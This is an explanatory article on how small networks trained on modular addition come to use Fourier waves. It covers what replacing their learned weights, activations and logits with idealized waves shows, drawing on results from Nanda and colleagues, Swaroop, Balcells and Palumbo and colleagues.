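# Replacing the parts of modular addition networks with idealized Fourier versions, and what loss recovered says about the explanation

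## What is a modular addition network, and why replace its parts with exact waves?

A modular addition network is a small neural network trained only to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. Such networks are a test case in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a network's weights to work out what computation it carries out. The task is small enough to check every possible input, and the trained weights look like sine and cosine waves, although nobody built that pattern in. Several researchers have therefore replaced the learned weights with exact waves and measured how well the network still adds.

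### The task

A clock does modular addition with p = 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In symbols, c = (a + b) mod p, where a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. Experimenters usually choose a prime p, for a reason explained below. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses p = 23, where 17 + 9 gives 3, the remainder when 26 is divided by 23. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses p = 113 in its main experiment, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, each with one right answer out of 113.

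The input contains no information about the numbers' size or order. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, presented each number as a separate abstract symbol, and later experiments do the same with one-hot vectors. The one-hot vector for 5 is a list of 113 entries with a 1 in the place reserved for 5 and a 0 everywhere else. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this encoding represents categories without imposing a false numerical order on them. The vector for 5 is no closer to the vector for 6 than to the vector for 90, so any circular order in the weights must have come from training.

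### From two numbers to 113 scores

Nanda and colleagues' network is a one-layer transformer that takes the sequence "a b =" as input. Each symbol is a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by the embedding matrix picks out that symbol's stored list of 128 numbers. Four attention heads then carry information about a and b to the position of the "=" sign, where it enters a layer of 512 hidden neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which sets negative values to zero.

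Two more matrices, an output matrix and an unembedding matrix, convert the 512 neuron activations into 113 logits. A logit is a raw score for one candidate answer. No nonlinear step separates the two matrices, so one can multiply them together into a single matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns, the neuron-logit map W_L. (The transformer also has a path that bypasses the hidden neurons, but Nanda and colleagues found that their networks make little use of it.)

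Other experiments use networks without attention. The network in the blog post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* has 226 inputs (113 for a and 113 for b), 100 hidden neurons and 113 outputs. Each hidden neuron has one input weight for each possible value of a, one for each value of b, and one output weight for each candidate answer. Plotting any of these three lists of 113 weights in order of the corresponding value or answer shows whether it forms a wave.

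### Accuracy and cross-entropy

The network's answer is the candidate with the largest logit, and accuracy is the share of pairs for which that candidate is right. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the largest logit among the wrong ones. Any positive margin counts as a correct answer, so accuracy doesn't show how large the margin is.

Training works with a different score. The softmax function first turns logits into probabilities, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The cross-entropy loss for one pair is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the right answer. If f_c is the logit for candidate c and y is the right answer, that comes to

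loss = ln(Σ_c e^(f_c)) − f_y,

averaged over the pairs. Training changes the weights in small steps that tend to lower this average. A probability of 0.99 on the right answer costs 0.01. A uniform guess over 113 candidates costs ln 113 ≈ 4.73. A confident mistake costs more still: a probability of one in ten thousand on the right answer costs 9.21, and there is no upper limit.

The two scores are only loosely related. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that a network can answer every training pair correctly and still have any training loss between zero and ln p, because very small positive margins leave the probabilities close to uniform.

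Experimenters normally train the network on some of the pairs and hold back the rest to test whether it has learned to add or only memorized. Power and colleagues first reported grokking, in which a network soon gets every training pair right but does no better than chance on the held-out pairs, then gets those right too after much more training. In their main experiment, Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, and the jump in held-out accuracy came after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

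### Addition by waves

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of p numbers as a constant plus a set of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles over the list. Mathematicians write Z_p for the numbers 0 to p − 1 with addition modulo p, and for a list v on Z_p with p odd the formula is

v[j] = m + Σ_k r_k cos(w_k j + φ_k), with w_k = 2πk/p and k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

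Here m is the mean of the list, r_k is the size of the wave at frequency k, and φ_k is its phase, which shifts the wave sideways. For p = 113, the mean and two numbers for each of the 56 frequencies make 113 numbers, as many as in the original list. The rewriting loses nothing, and it works for any list, including random noise. The discovery is that so few of the waves matter in a trained network. Nanda and colleagues' network relies almost entirely on five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), called its key frequencies.

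From this pattern Nanda and colleagues inferred an algorithm in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into angles, w_k a and w_k b, one pair for each key frequency. The network holds each angle as its cosine and sine, which is to say as a point on a circle.
2. Attention and the hidden neurons add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry. The cosine of the summed angle, w_k(a+b), is the product of the two cosines minus the product of the two sines. To get its sine, multiply each angle's sine by the other angle's cosine and add the two products.
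3. The neuron-logit map gives candidate c a logit that is a weighted sum, over the key frequencies, of cos(w_k(a+b−c)).

Adding p to a number adds exactly k full turns to its angle, so remainders need no separate calculation. The last step is linear, because cos(w_k(a+b−c)) equals cos(w_k(a+b)) cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b)) sin(w_k c), which a fixed matrix of cosines and sines of w_k c can compute from the results of the step before. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes the same procedure as rotating a circle by a, then by b, then back by c, and scoring each c by how close the circle ends up to its starting position.

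A case with p = 7 is small enough to do by hand. Take a = 3 and b = 6, so that the right answer is 9 − 7 = 2, and use only the frequency k = 1, for which one step is 360°/7 ≈ 51.4°. The angles are 154.3° and 308.6°. They add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn and 102.9°, exactly two steps. The logits are the cosines of the angles between that point and each candidate:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
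|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(w_1(9 − c)) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The peak is at 2, with a margin of 0.38 over the neighbours. Adding the waves for k = 2 and k = 3 makes the peak much sharper, with a sum of 3 at c = 2 and −0.5 at every other candidate. The example also shows that loss can change while accuracy stays the same. With the single wave in the table, softmax gives the right answer a probability of only 31%, for a loss of 1.18 (a uniform guess over seven candidates has a loss of 1.95). Multiplying all seven logits by ten lowers the loss to about 0.05 without changing the answer, which was already correct.

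At p = 113, a single wave is hardly usable because the next-highest candidates score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Which candidates come so close depends on the frequency. For k = 14, they are the ones eight places away from the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full 113. The wave at k = 35 has a value of about −0.99 at those same candidates, so adding the two waves brings their score close to 0, against 2 for the right answer. A prime p also ensures that every frequency has its maximum only at the right answer, whereas with p = 12 and k = 2, candidates 1 and 7 would tie.

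Adding the angles requires products such as cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b), and a layer of ReLU neurons has no multiplication built in. Attention can supply some of these products. For networks without attention, He and colleagues explain how the products arise using a neuron that squares its input instead of applying ReLU. If the input is cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ), squaring it produces the cross term 2 cos(w_k a + φ) cos(w_k b + φ). This equals cos(w_k(a+b) + 2φ) + cos(w_k(a−b)), and the first of these two terms contains the sum a + b that the network needs. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the |x| part plays much the same role as the square. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with |x| or x² in a network they had already trained, it still got every pair right.

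### What a replacement is meant to test

A learned list of weights can be split into a fitted wave and a residual, which is whatever remains after subtracting the wave. If the network computes with the wave and the residual is only noise left over from training, then an exact wave should do the same job. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* predicted, before testing it, that the neurons' input and output weights could be replaced with cosine approximations with little loss of accuracy. Nanda and colleagues also made replacements in their transformer to check that their description matched how the network works, and some of the replacements even lowered the loss.

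Putting the wave into the network and running it directly tests whether the errors in the fit change the answer. A close fit means only that the residual is small compared with the wave. Because a logit adds up contributions from hundreds of neurons, small errors that all point the same way could still change the answer, and large errors might cancel.

What one finds out is less clear than it looks, because such a test can mix up three questions.

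**Do the waves resemble the weights?** We can check this by comparing their shapes, without running the network. Waves that match the weights poorly can still perform well. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks at p = 97 and found input weights close to square waves, which alternate between a high and a low level and take intermediate values only near the change of sign. A cosine has a different shape, yet networks that Swaroop rebuilt with cosines throughout got more than 99.9% of the held-out pairs right. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* similarly describes its own cosines as imperfect representations of the weights but reasonable approximations of their function.

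Waves can solve modular addition without a trained network, as in the p = 7 example. *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* uses 512 neurons with random frequencies and phases to build a network that adds perfectly without any training. High accuracy after a replacement therefore comes partly from trigonometry, and it doesn't show that a trained network must work this way. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that Fourier features can represent modular addition and that training doesn't have to find them.

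**Do the waves reproduce what the original network does?** This is the most demanding of the three questions because it covers the network's wrong answers and its confidence as well as its right answers. Two formulas can both add correctly and still produce different logits. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks whose logits follow the "clock" form cos(w_k(a+b−c)) and others whose logits follow a "pizza" form, the same cosine multiplied by |cos(w_k(a−b)/2)|. For an odd prime p that extra factor is never zero, so in exact arithmetic both forms peak at the right answer for every pair, and accuracy alone could not distinguish them. The philosophical paper *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes a more general version of the problem, in which two models match a phenomenon's outputs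 perfectly but only one shares its structure.

Another of Swaroop's experiments shows the widest gap between solving the task and reproducing the network. After training with 30% of the labels deliberately wrong, the original networks got only 0.40% of held-out pairs right on average, while versions rebuilt from ideal waves got 95.8%. Because the rebuilt networks are so much more accurate, they are poor copies of the originals and give different answers on at least 95% of the held-out pairs. Swaroop takes the result as evidence that the originals had already encoded the algorithm while memorizing. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the networks' internals that was not evident from their answers.

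## How are the waves fitted and put into the network?

Researchers have replaced input weights, hidden neurons, the neuron-logit map and even the final logits with exact waves. The fitting takes a few lines of code because nearly all of it uses the discrete Fourier transform. Other choices matter more, such as whether the ReLU still runs afterwards and what to do with neurons that no wave fits well.

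### From a list of weights to a wave

Take a hidden neuron in a network without attention, and let v be its list of p input weights for a. For every frequency k, compute two sums over the list:

C_k = (2/p) Σ_j v[j] cos(w_k j) and S_k = (2/p) Σ_j v[j] sin(w_k j).

The amplitude r_k is √(C_k² + S_k²), and the phase φ_k is atan2(−S_k, C_k), where atan2 is the two-argument arctangent. This is how He and colleagues compute amplitudes and phases. The idealized replacement is m + r_k cos(w_k j + φ_k), where the offset m is the mean of the list and w_k is the frequency with the largest amplitude. A least-squares fit would give the same numbers, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full list.

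In an invented example with p = 7, a neuron's seven input weights for a have a mean of 0.1 and amplitudes of 0.17, 0.99 and 0.21 at k = 1, 2 and 3, so the dominant frequency is k = 2. At that frequency, C_2 = 0.978 and S_2 = 0.136, which give an amplitude of 0.988 and a phase of −7.9°.

| Value of a | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weight | 1.10 | −0.20 | −0.50 | 0.60 | 1.00 | −0.80 | −0.50 |
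| Fitted wave | 1.08 | 0.01 | −0.84 | 0.60 | 0.82 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| Residual | 0.02 | −0.21 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −0.08 | −0.25 |

The fraction of variance explained compares the residual with the spread of the original weights around their mean. The squared residuals add up to 0.265 and the squared deviations from the mean to 3.68, so the fraction is 1 − 0.265/3.68, or 92.8%.

A wave that explains 93% of the variance in the weights is strong evidence of a real wave at p = 113, but fairly weak evidence at p = 7. With seven weights there are only three waves to choose from, and the best of them explains about 61% of the variance of random noise on average. With 113 weights and 56 waves, the best one explains about 8%.

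The neuron's input weights for b and its output weights are treated the same way. The embedding matrix in Nanda and colleagues' transformer has 128 rows of 113 numbers. A single row can contain several frequencies, so one keeps all the key frequencies in each row, not just the largest. To find them, they took the Fourier transform of every row and combined the 128 results at each frequency into one overall size. Six frequencies stood out, and the later layers made significant use of five of them.

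### Activations, output weights and logits

A neuron's activation depends on both inputs, so its activations form a table with p rows and p columns, one entry for each pair (a, b). Nanda and colleagues approximated each neuron's table, taken after the ReLU, with a polynomial of degree 2 in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. You can code this by regressing the table on nine functions: a constant, cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b), sin(w_k b), and the four products of a function of a with a function of b. (Squares such as cos²(w_k a) are also of degree 2, and including them adds four more functions.) You then repeat the regression for each key frequency and keep the best fit. For 433 of the 512 neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance.

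Attention needs a slightly different function. The "=" position divides nearly all its attention between a and b, and each head's share for a is close to

0.5 + α(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)),

with α, β and k fitted separately for each of the four heads. This explains between 97.9% and 99.1% of the variance. The real shares come from a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Nanda and colleagues also replaced the sigmoid with the best-fitting straight line, which tests whether the curve matters.

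For the neuron-logit map W_L, the Fourier transform runs over the 113 candidate answers. Each neuron's column of output weights becomes one cosine coefficient and one sine coefficient per key frequency. Collect the cosine coefficients of all 512 neurons into a vector u_k and the sine coefficients into a vector v_k, and the replacement for the weight from neuron n to candidate c is

Σ_k (u_k[n] cos(w_k c) + v_k[n] sin(w_k c)).

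With five key frequencies, that leaves ten directions. The residual was less than 0.55% of the size of W_L, where size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. Squaring this ratio makes it comparable to a fraction of variance left unexplained and gives about 0.003%, so the fit is far closer than any of those for neurons or attention.

Nanda and colleagues also used the ten directions to see what the output weights extract from the 512 activations. For each direction, they multiplied the activations by the coefficients in u_k or v_k and summed the products. For the cosine direction at k = 14, the result was mostly 44.6 cos(w_k a) cos(w_k b) − 43.6 sin(w_k a) sin(w_k b). In an exact multiple of cos(w_k(a+b)), the two coefficients have the same size, so they used 44.1 for both. Across the ten directions, single terms like this explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance.

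The most drastic replacement swaps the whole network for a formula, Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)), that gives each logit directly. The five coefficients α_k are fitted by ordinary least squares over all 113 × 113 × 113 logits. The fitted formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

### Does the ReLU still run?

Idealized weights go in before the nonlinearity, and the network then runs as usual. Idealized activations go in after it, so earlier parts of the network no longer affect those neurons.

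Suppose the invented neuron has the same list of weights for b as for a. For the pair (1, 6), the learned weights add up to −0.70 and the fitted ones to −0.24. That gap is large for a neuron of this size, but ReLU turns both sums into zero, which removes the error. For the pair (4, 3), the sums are 1.60 and 1.42. ReLU leaves both unchanged, so the whole error carries through to the logits. The effect of a poor fit therefore depends on which input pairs it affects, and the fraction of variance explained for the weights doesn't measure that.

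Replacing weights tests the whole algorithm more strictly than replacing activations does, because the waves and the ReLU together have to compute the products needed for addition. Swaroop replaced the weights in networks of 256 neurons at p = 97. Replacing activations supplies the products directly, so it tests whether the rest of the network can work with the fitted function but doesn't show how the network computes that function.

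### Degree 1 or degree 2?

Researchers disagree about which function to fit to first-layer neurons. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) fitted one wave in a plus one wave in b, cos(w_k a + φ_a) + cos(w_k b + φ_b), which has degree 1 because it contains no products. They report a very close fit to the first layer in networks with one to four layers. In networks without attention, they could replace every neuron in every layer with functions of this kind and keep 100% accuracy. For most combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a pull towards small weights), this worked in all ten training runs. In transformers with more than one layer, neurons in later layers also needed waves in a + b.

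*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who used degree 2 throughout. But McCracken and colleagues fitted the neuron's input, before the ReLU, while Nanda and colleagues fitted its output.

Consider a ReLU neuron whose input is exactly one wave in a plus one wave in b, of equal size and with no bias. For large p, the best degree-1 function explains 74% of the variance of its output, and a degree-2 fit using the nine functions listed above explains 96%. A neuron that fits McCracken and colleagues' description perfectly would therefore pass Nanda and colleagues' 85% mark with a degree-2 fit and fail it with a degree-1 fit, which resolves most of the apparent conflict.

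In a transformer with learned attention, Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four heads multiply waves in a by waves in b. If so, some products already exist before the neurons' ReLU. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked for signs of this with principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a group of neurons. They applied it to the inputs of neurons that share a frequency. In a transformer with learned attention, two patterns explained more than 99% of the variance.

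Two patterns alone would not settle the matter, because a group of neurons that had already computed cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) would need only two as well. The shape is more informative. Neurons of that kind would place every input pair on a ring, and the plot shows a filled disc, as one expects from adding a wave in a to a wave in b with the same phase. (When the network received the embeddings of a and b side by side rather than added, there were four patterns of about 25% each, which also agrees with degree 1.)

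So the evidence favours degree 1 for the inputs to most first-layer neurons. The networks may differ, though, since McCracken and colleagues generally trained on 90% of the pairs, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30%. Fitting both functions to the neuron inputs in Nanda and colleagues' network would be a more direct test.

A degree-1 function can replace a neuron's input but not its output, because without products the logits are just a function of a plus a function of b. He and colleagues tested something very close to this by removing the nonlinearity from a trained network with p = 23, so that each neuron passed its input on unchanged. Accuracy fell to 4.1%, about the same as guessing.

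### Amplitudes, biases and neurons that fit badly

Swaroop's main procedure keeps only two things from the learned weights: each neuron's frequency, taken from the input weights for a, and one phase from each of its three lists. It sets every amplitude to 1 and every bias to 0. A second version keeps learned amplitudes, offsets and biases. To estimate the amplitudes and offsets, Swaroop took a high level H (the 90th percentile of the positive weights) and a low level L (the 10th percentile of the negative weights), and used (H − L)/2 as the amplitude and (H + L)/2 as the offset. This method suits the square waves that Swaroop also tried.

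For fully trained networks with correct labels, the cosine version got 99.96% of held-out pairs right with amplitudes of 1 and 99.97% with learned ones. The choice of amplitudes mattered much more for memorization checkpoints, copies saved when the network first fitted 99% of its training pairs but still got almost none of the held-out ones right. There the cosine version scored 81% with amplitudes of 1 and only 45% with learned amplitudes and biases. Because keeping more of what the network had learned made the replacement worse at addition, the 81% measures what one can build from the network's frequencies and phases more than what the network itself was doing.

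Setting amplitudes to 1 also rules out a fair comparison of losses, because it changes the scale of the logits.

One can read all three phases at the dominant frequency of the weights for a, or read each phase at the dominant frequency of its own list. In fully trained networks, the three lists have the same dominant frequency in about 96% of neurons, so the choice hardly matters. In the memorization checkpoints, they agree in only about 16% of neurons, and the two methods could produce quite different networks.

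Some neurons don't fit any wave well. Nanda and colleagues left their 79 worst-fitting neurons unchanged, so those neurons could still do things that the Fourier account doesn't describe. The stricter option is to set them to zero. Swaroop sorted neurons with a periodicity score, which is the size of the largest Fourier component of the input weights divided by the average size. Random weights score 2 to 3, and Swaroop counted neurons above 7.5 as structured. Zeroing the rest changed accuracy by 0.0004 on average. The highest possible score is (p − 1)/2, or 48 at p = 97, so the same threshold would be useless for a very small p.

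This doesn't hold for the networks Swaroop trained with GELU and SiLU, two smooth activation functions similar to ReLU. When only the structured neurons were kept, accuracy fell from 99.9% to 98.4% for GELU and from 99.4% to 95.6% for SiLU, so the neurons without a clear wave also contributed to accuracy in those networks.

The number of parts replaced at once also matters. Nanda and colleagues mostly replaced one component and kept the learned weights around it. Swaroop replaced the input and output weights of every neuron together, so errors in one layer can add to errors in the next or cancel them.

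### How many numbers are left?

A replacement with few free numbers leaves little room for anything that the explanation doesn't mention. These are the counts for the main choices:

| Replacement | Numbers before | Numbers after |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix, key frequencies only | 14,464 | 1,280 |
| Activation table of one neuron, degree 2 | 12,769 | 9 |
| Neuron-logit map, ten directions | 57,856 | 5,120 |
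| All logits, one coefficient per key frequency | 1,442,897 | 5 |
| Swaroop's whole network, amplitudes 1 and biases 0 | 74,496 | 1,024 |
| Swaroop's whole network, learned amplitudes, offsets and biases | 74,752 | 2,816 |

The 1,024 numbers are a frequency and three phases for each of 256 neurons. The fuller version adds three amplitudes, three offsets and a bias, for a total of eleven numbers per neuron. In structured neurons the output phase is almost exactly the sum of the two input phases, so imposing that rule would reduce the simpler version to three numbers per neuron, or 768 in all.

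Activation tables and logits are outputs rather than parameters, so their rows in the table overstate the saving. A better measure for Nanda and colleagues' transformer is the number of learned parameters that still affect the answer. The original network has about 227,000. If the activations of all 512 neurons were replaced and the little-used path around them were cut, the embeddings, the attention heads and the neurons' input weights would no longer affect the answer. About 85,000 numbers would remain, nearly all of them in the two output matrices. Replacing the neuron-logit map as well would bring the total below 10,000.

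Nanda and colleagues replaced only 433 neurons, and the other 79 still depend on the embeddings, the attention heads and their own input weights. That leaves about 175,000 numbers in use, more than three quarters of the original count.

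## What happens to a grokked transformer when its parts are replaced?

Nanda and colleagues ran the original replacement tests on their main one-layer transformer, which adds modulo 113 with five key frequencies. The network still gave the right answers with idealized parts in place, and its loss usually fell. But they did not test several parts of the network, and later researchers have tested only some of those.

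### One part at a time

The original network has a test loss (the loss on held-out pairs) of 2.41 × 10⁻⁷, which means that on average it assigns only about one four-millionth of the probability to wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues changed one part, left the others unchanged, and measured the loss again.

| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Activations of 433 neurons replaced with degree-2 polynomials | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
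| Neurons cut down to their cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)) terms | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Logits cut down to the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Activations projected onto the ten directions of W_L | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| The same ten directions removed from the activations | 5.27 |
| Logits replaced with the fitted formula Σ_k α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)) | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

All but one of these losses are too small for the network to have answered even one held-out pair wrong. When the network is wrong, it gives the right answer a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Averaged over the roughly 8,900 held-out pairs, one mistake would add at least about 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is hundreds of times the original loss.

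Replacing neurons with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the two terms in a + b is a much larger change, because it deletes the constant, the single waves in a and in b, and the terms in a − b. The single waves alone account for about three quarters of the variance in an ideal ReLU neuron, so this removes most of the activation, yet the loss fell by 77%. The deleted terms can be large in each neuron and still matter little, because they mostly cancel when the output weights add up hundreds of neurons.

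For the logits, Nanda and colleagues took each candidate answer's table of 113 × 113 logits and rewrote it as a sum of waves in a and b. They kept 40 of the 12,769 components, eight for each key frequency, and the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one key frequency instead raised the loss significantly, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. (They also used two versions of this test to follow training: restricted loss keeps only the key frequencies, and excluded loss removes only those.)

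The test with ten directions is weaker evidence than it looks. Projecting onto them keeps only the part of the 512 activations that the ten-direction version of W_L responds to. The ten numbers left for each pair are still learned values and haven't been replaced with a wave, so the test only shows where the useful information is. The result also follows largely from the close fit of W_L, since a matrix made almost entirely of ten directions barely responds to anything else.

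Removing the ten directions gave a loss of 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess. Logits unrelated to the right answer always do worse than uniform ones, and random logits with a spread of about one unit would give roughly this loss. The higher loss therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the network computes something misleading.

The fitted formula replaces the most of the network and has the lowest loss in the table, although it doesn't account for 5% of the variance in the logits. Nanda and colleagues took the improvements as support for their explanation.

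### The neurons, attention and embedding that stayed as learned

The polynomials replaced 433 neurons and left 79 untouched. Balcells (2024), in *Grokking Modular Addition*, measured what those 79 contribute. Balcells almost certainly studied the same network, because the key frequencies, the split into 433 and 79 neurons, and the 44 neurons at k = 14 all match. The results are therefore a second set of measurements rather than an independent replication.

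Balcells computed the loss over all 12,769 pairs, including the training pairs. The original network's loss was 2.02 × 10⁻⁷. Reducing the 433 neurons to waves and leaving the other 79 as learned lowered it to 1.87 × 10⁻⁷. Removing the 79 as well raised it to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, so these neurons help, but the network still adds perfectly without them. Removing the 44 neurons at k = 14 raised the loss far more, to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, and removing the 64 at k = 52 raised it to 0.024.

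Balcells also found that the 79 neurons seem to be active on every input. A ReLU that never receives a negative number passes its input on unchanged, so these neurons can't multiply waves. Any products of waves in their output must already have been in their input, and attention could have produced them.

The two sets of measurements don't agree closely. The polynomials raised the loss by 3% for Nanda and colleagues and lowered it by 7% for Balcells. The gap is wider for the terms in a + b. Balcells cut the logits down to those terms and got a loss of 1.05 × 10⁻⁹, about a fiftieth of the 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ that Nanda and colleagues got by cutting down the neurons. The two cuts should have nearly the same effect, because the step from neurons to logits is linear. The choice of pairs can't explain the difference. Held-out pairs make up 70% of the total, so even if all of Balcells's loss came from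 them, their average loss would be only 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. The difference may come from a bias correction in Balcells's code, which is based on the original logits. Details of the procedure can change losses this small by more than a factor of ten.

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues report replacing the sigmoid in attention with a straight line, which lowered the loss to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. Before the sigmoid, each head has one learned score for every possible number, and a single wave explains between 92.4% and 99.1% of the variance in those scores. Replacing the sigmoid doesn't test these waves, and the appendix doesn't report the loss with the fitted waves in place of the scores.

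Setting the output of the attention heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3. Without the heads, no information about a or b reaches the "=" position, so the network gives every pair the same logits and is confidently wrong on nearly all of them.

The path around the heads was just as necessary, and setting it to zero gave a loss of 19.1. This path carries only the vector for the "=" sign, which is the same for every pair, so replacing it with its average would have changed nothing. The damage comes entirely from replacing it with zero. The vector presumably acts as a constant offset that determines where each ReLU switches on. The Fourier explanation leaves out this offset, even though the network fails without it.

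The path around the hidden neurons matters much less. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, and setting it to its average raised the loss to 7.25 × 10⁻⁷. Nanda and colleagues decided they could ignore the path because the loss was still tiny. In their two-layer transformers, setting the path to its average lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 98.7%.

Nanda and colleagues give no loss for an idealized embedding. The closest later work, *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), describes transformers that start training with sines and cosines at the same five frequencies in their embeddings, and others with fixed, uniform attention. In both cases the remaining weights can adapt to the idealized part during training, so a good result wouldn't show that a finished network still performs well when that part is replaced.

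### Other networks and other operations

Nanda and colleagues repeated the frequency test on four more networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network had its own three or four key frequencies. Keeping only those frequencies lowered the loss from just over 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in all four networks, and removing them raised it to between 6.5 and 11. This close agreement across separate networks is better evidence than a second test of the main network would be.

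The fitted formula for the logits is less dependable. In most of the one-layer networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, it explained about 90% of the variance or more. In one network trained on 80% of the pairs, it explained only 63.9%, although that network gets more than 99.95% of held-out pairs right. They don't report that network's loss when the formula replaces its logits, which would have been a harder test than the one on the main network.

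*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applies the frequency test to transformers trained on several kinds of modular arithmetic. For addition, frequencies other than the key ones had a negligible effect on the loss. For subtraction, keeping only the key frequencies made the loss significantly worse, and the network also depended on several frequencies that didn't count as key. Removing small Fourier components therefore doesn't always produce the improvement that Nanda and colleagues saw.

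A replacement can also fail because its waves run over the numbers in the wrong order. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained the same kind of transformer to multiply modulo 113. With the numbers in their usual order, no single frequency dominated any of the 512 neurons. Nguyen then sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithm, the exponent to which 3 must be raised to give each number modulo 113. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents, so the task becomes addition modulo 112. In the new order, 496 neurons had more than 85% of their Fourier energy at one frequency. Nguyen didn't put waves into the network, but waves in the usual order would have been a poor substitute for those neurons.

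### Replacing one step, or everything up to it

Parts that work well when replaced separately might not work together, because each part then receives slightly wrong input from the one before. With this in mind, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) tested Nanda and colleagues' explanation in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They wrote the explanation as a program with the three steps of the original algorithm. In the network, the embedding matrix first turns a and b into angles. Attention and the input layer of the hidden neurons then add the angles, and the two output matrices score the candidates.

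The program uses a few cosines and sines, while the network uses long lists of activations. To translate between them for modular addition, Palumbo and colleagues fitted two sets of linear maps to the training pairs, one from activations to program values and one back. They then stated four conditions, which they call axioms, for a valid explanation.

- **Component equivalence.** Take the program values from the network's activations just before a step, and let the program carry out that step. The result should match the values in the network just after it.
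- **Prefix equivalence.** Let the program run from the original input up to and including a step. The result should again match the values in the network at that point.
- **Component replaceability.** Replace one step of the network with the program's version, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish. The final answer should be the same as the original network's.
- **Prefix replaceability.** Do the same, but let the program carry out every step up to that point.

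For the pair (100, 50), in the component test of the second step, the program adds angles from the network's own embedding, including any errors in them. In the prefix test, the program computes the exact angles for 100 and 50 itself. The two tests are identical for the first step because nothing comes before it.

Each condition has an error rate, the share of inputs on which its two sides differ. To be cautious, Palumbo and colleagues report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The replaceability tests compare the final answer with the original network's answer rather than the correct one, but this makes little difference for a network that is almost always right.

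### The error rates for modular addition

Palumbo and colleagues report an error rate of 0.000335 for modular addition. This is the upper limit on the error rate given zero mismatches in about 8,900 held-out pairs.

This partly fills the gap that Nanda and colleagues left. Palumbo and colleagues replace the first step by computing exact cosines and sines, turning them into embeddings with a linear map, and passing these to the network's own attention and neurons. This idealized embedding changed none of the answers. Their replacement for the second step idealizes the whole hidden layer, so it should also cover the 79 neurons that the polynomials left out. However, they compare only the answers, so the loss under either replacement is still unknown.

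The equivalence results are harder to interpret because these two conditions require exact equality, and two continuous quantities almost never match exactly. Without rounding, the error rate was 1, meaning that every pair mismatched. Palumbo and colleagues therefore rounded the values before comparing them. Rounding to three decimal places was enough for the first step, but the error rate for the second stayed at 1 even when the values were rounded to one decimal place.

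For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues used a looser rule that counts two sets of values as equal if they lead to the same result in the rest of the program and in the rest of the network. The mismatches disappeared under this rule, but it largely turns a test of the network's internal values into another test of its final answers. The researchers acknowledge this trade-off and conclude from the simple rounding that the explanation doesn't fully capture the network's behaviour.

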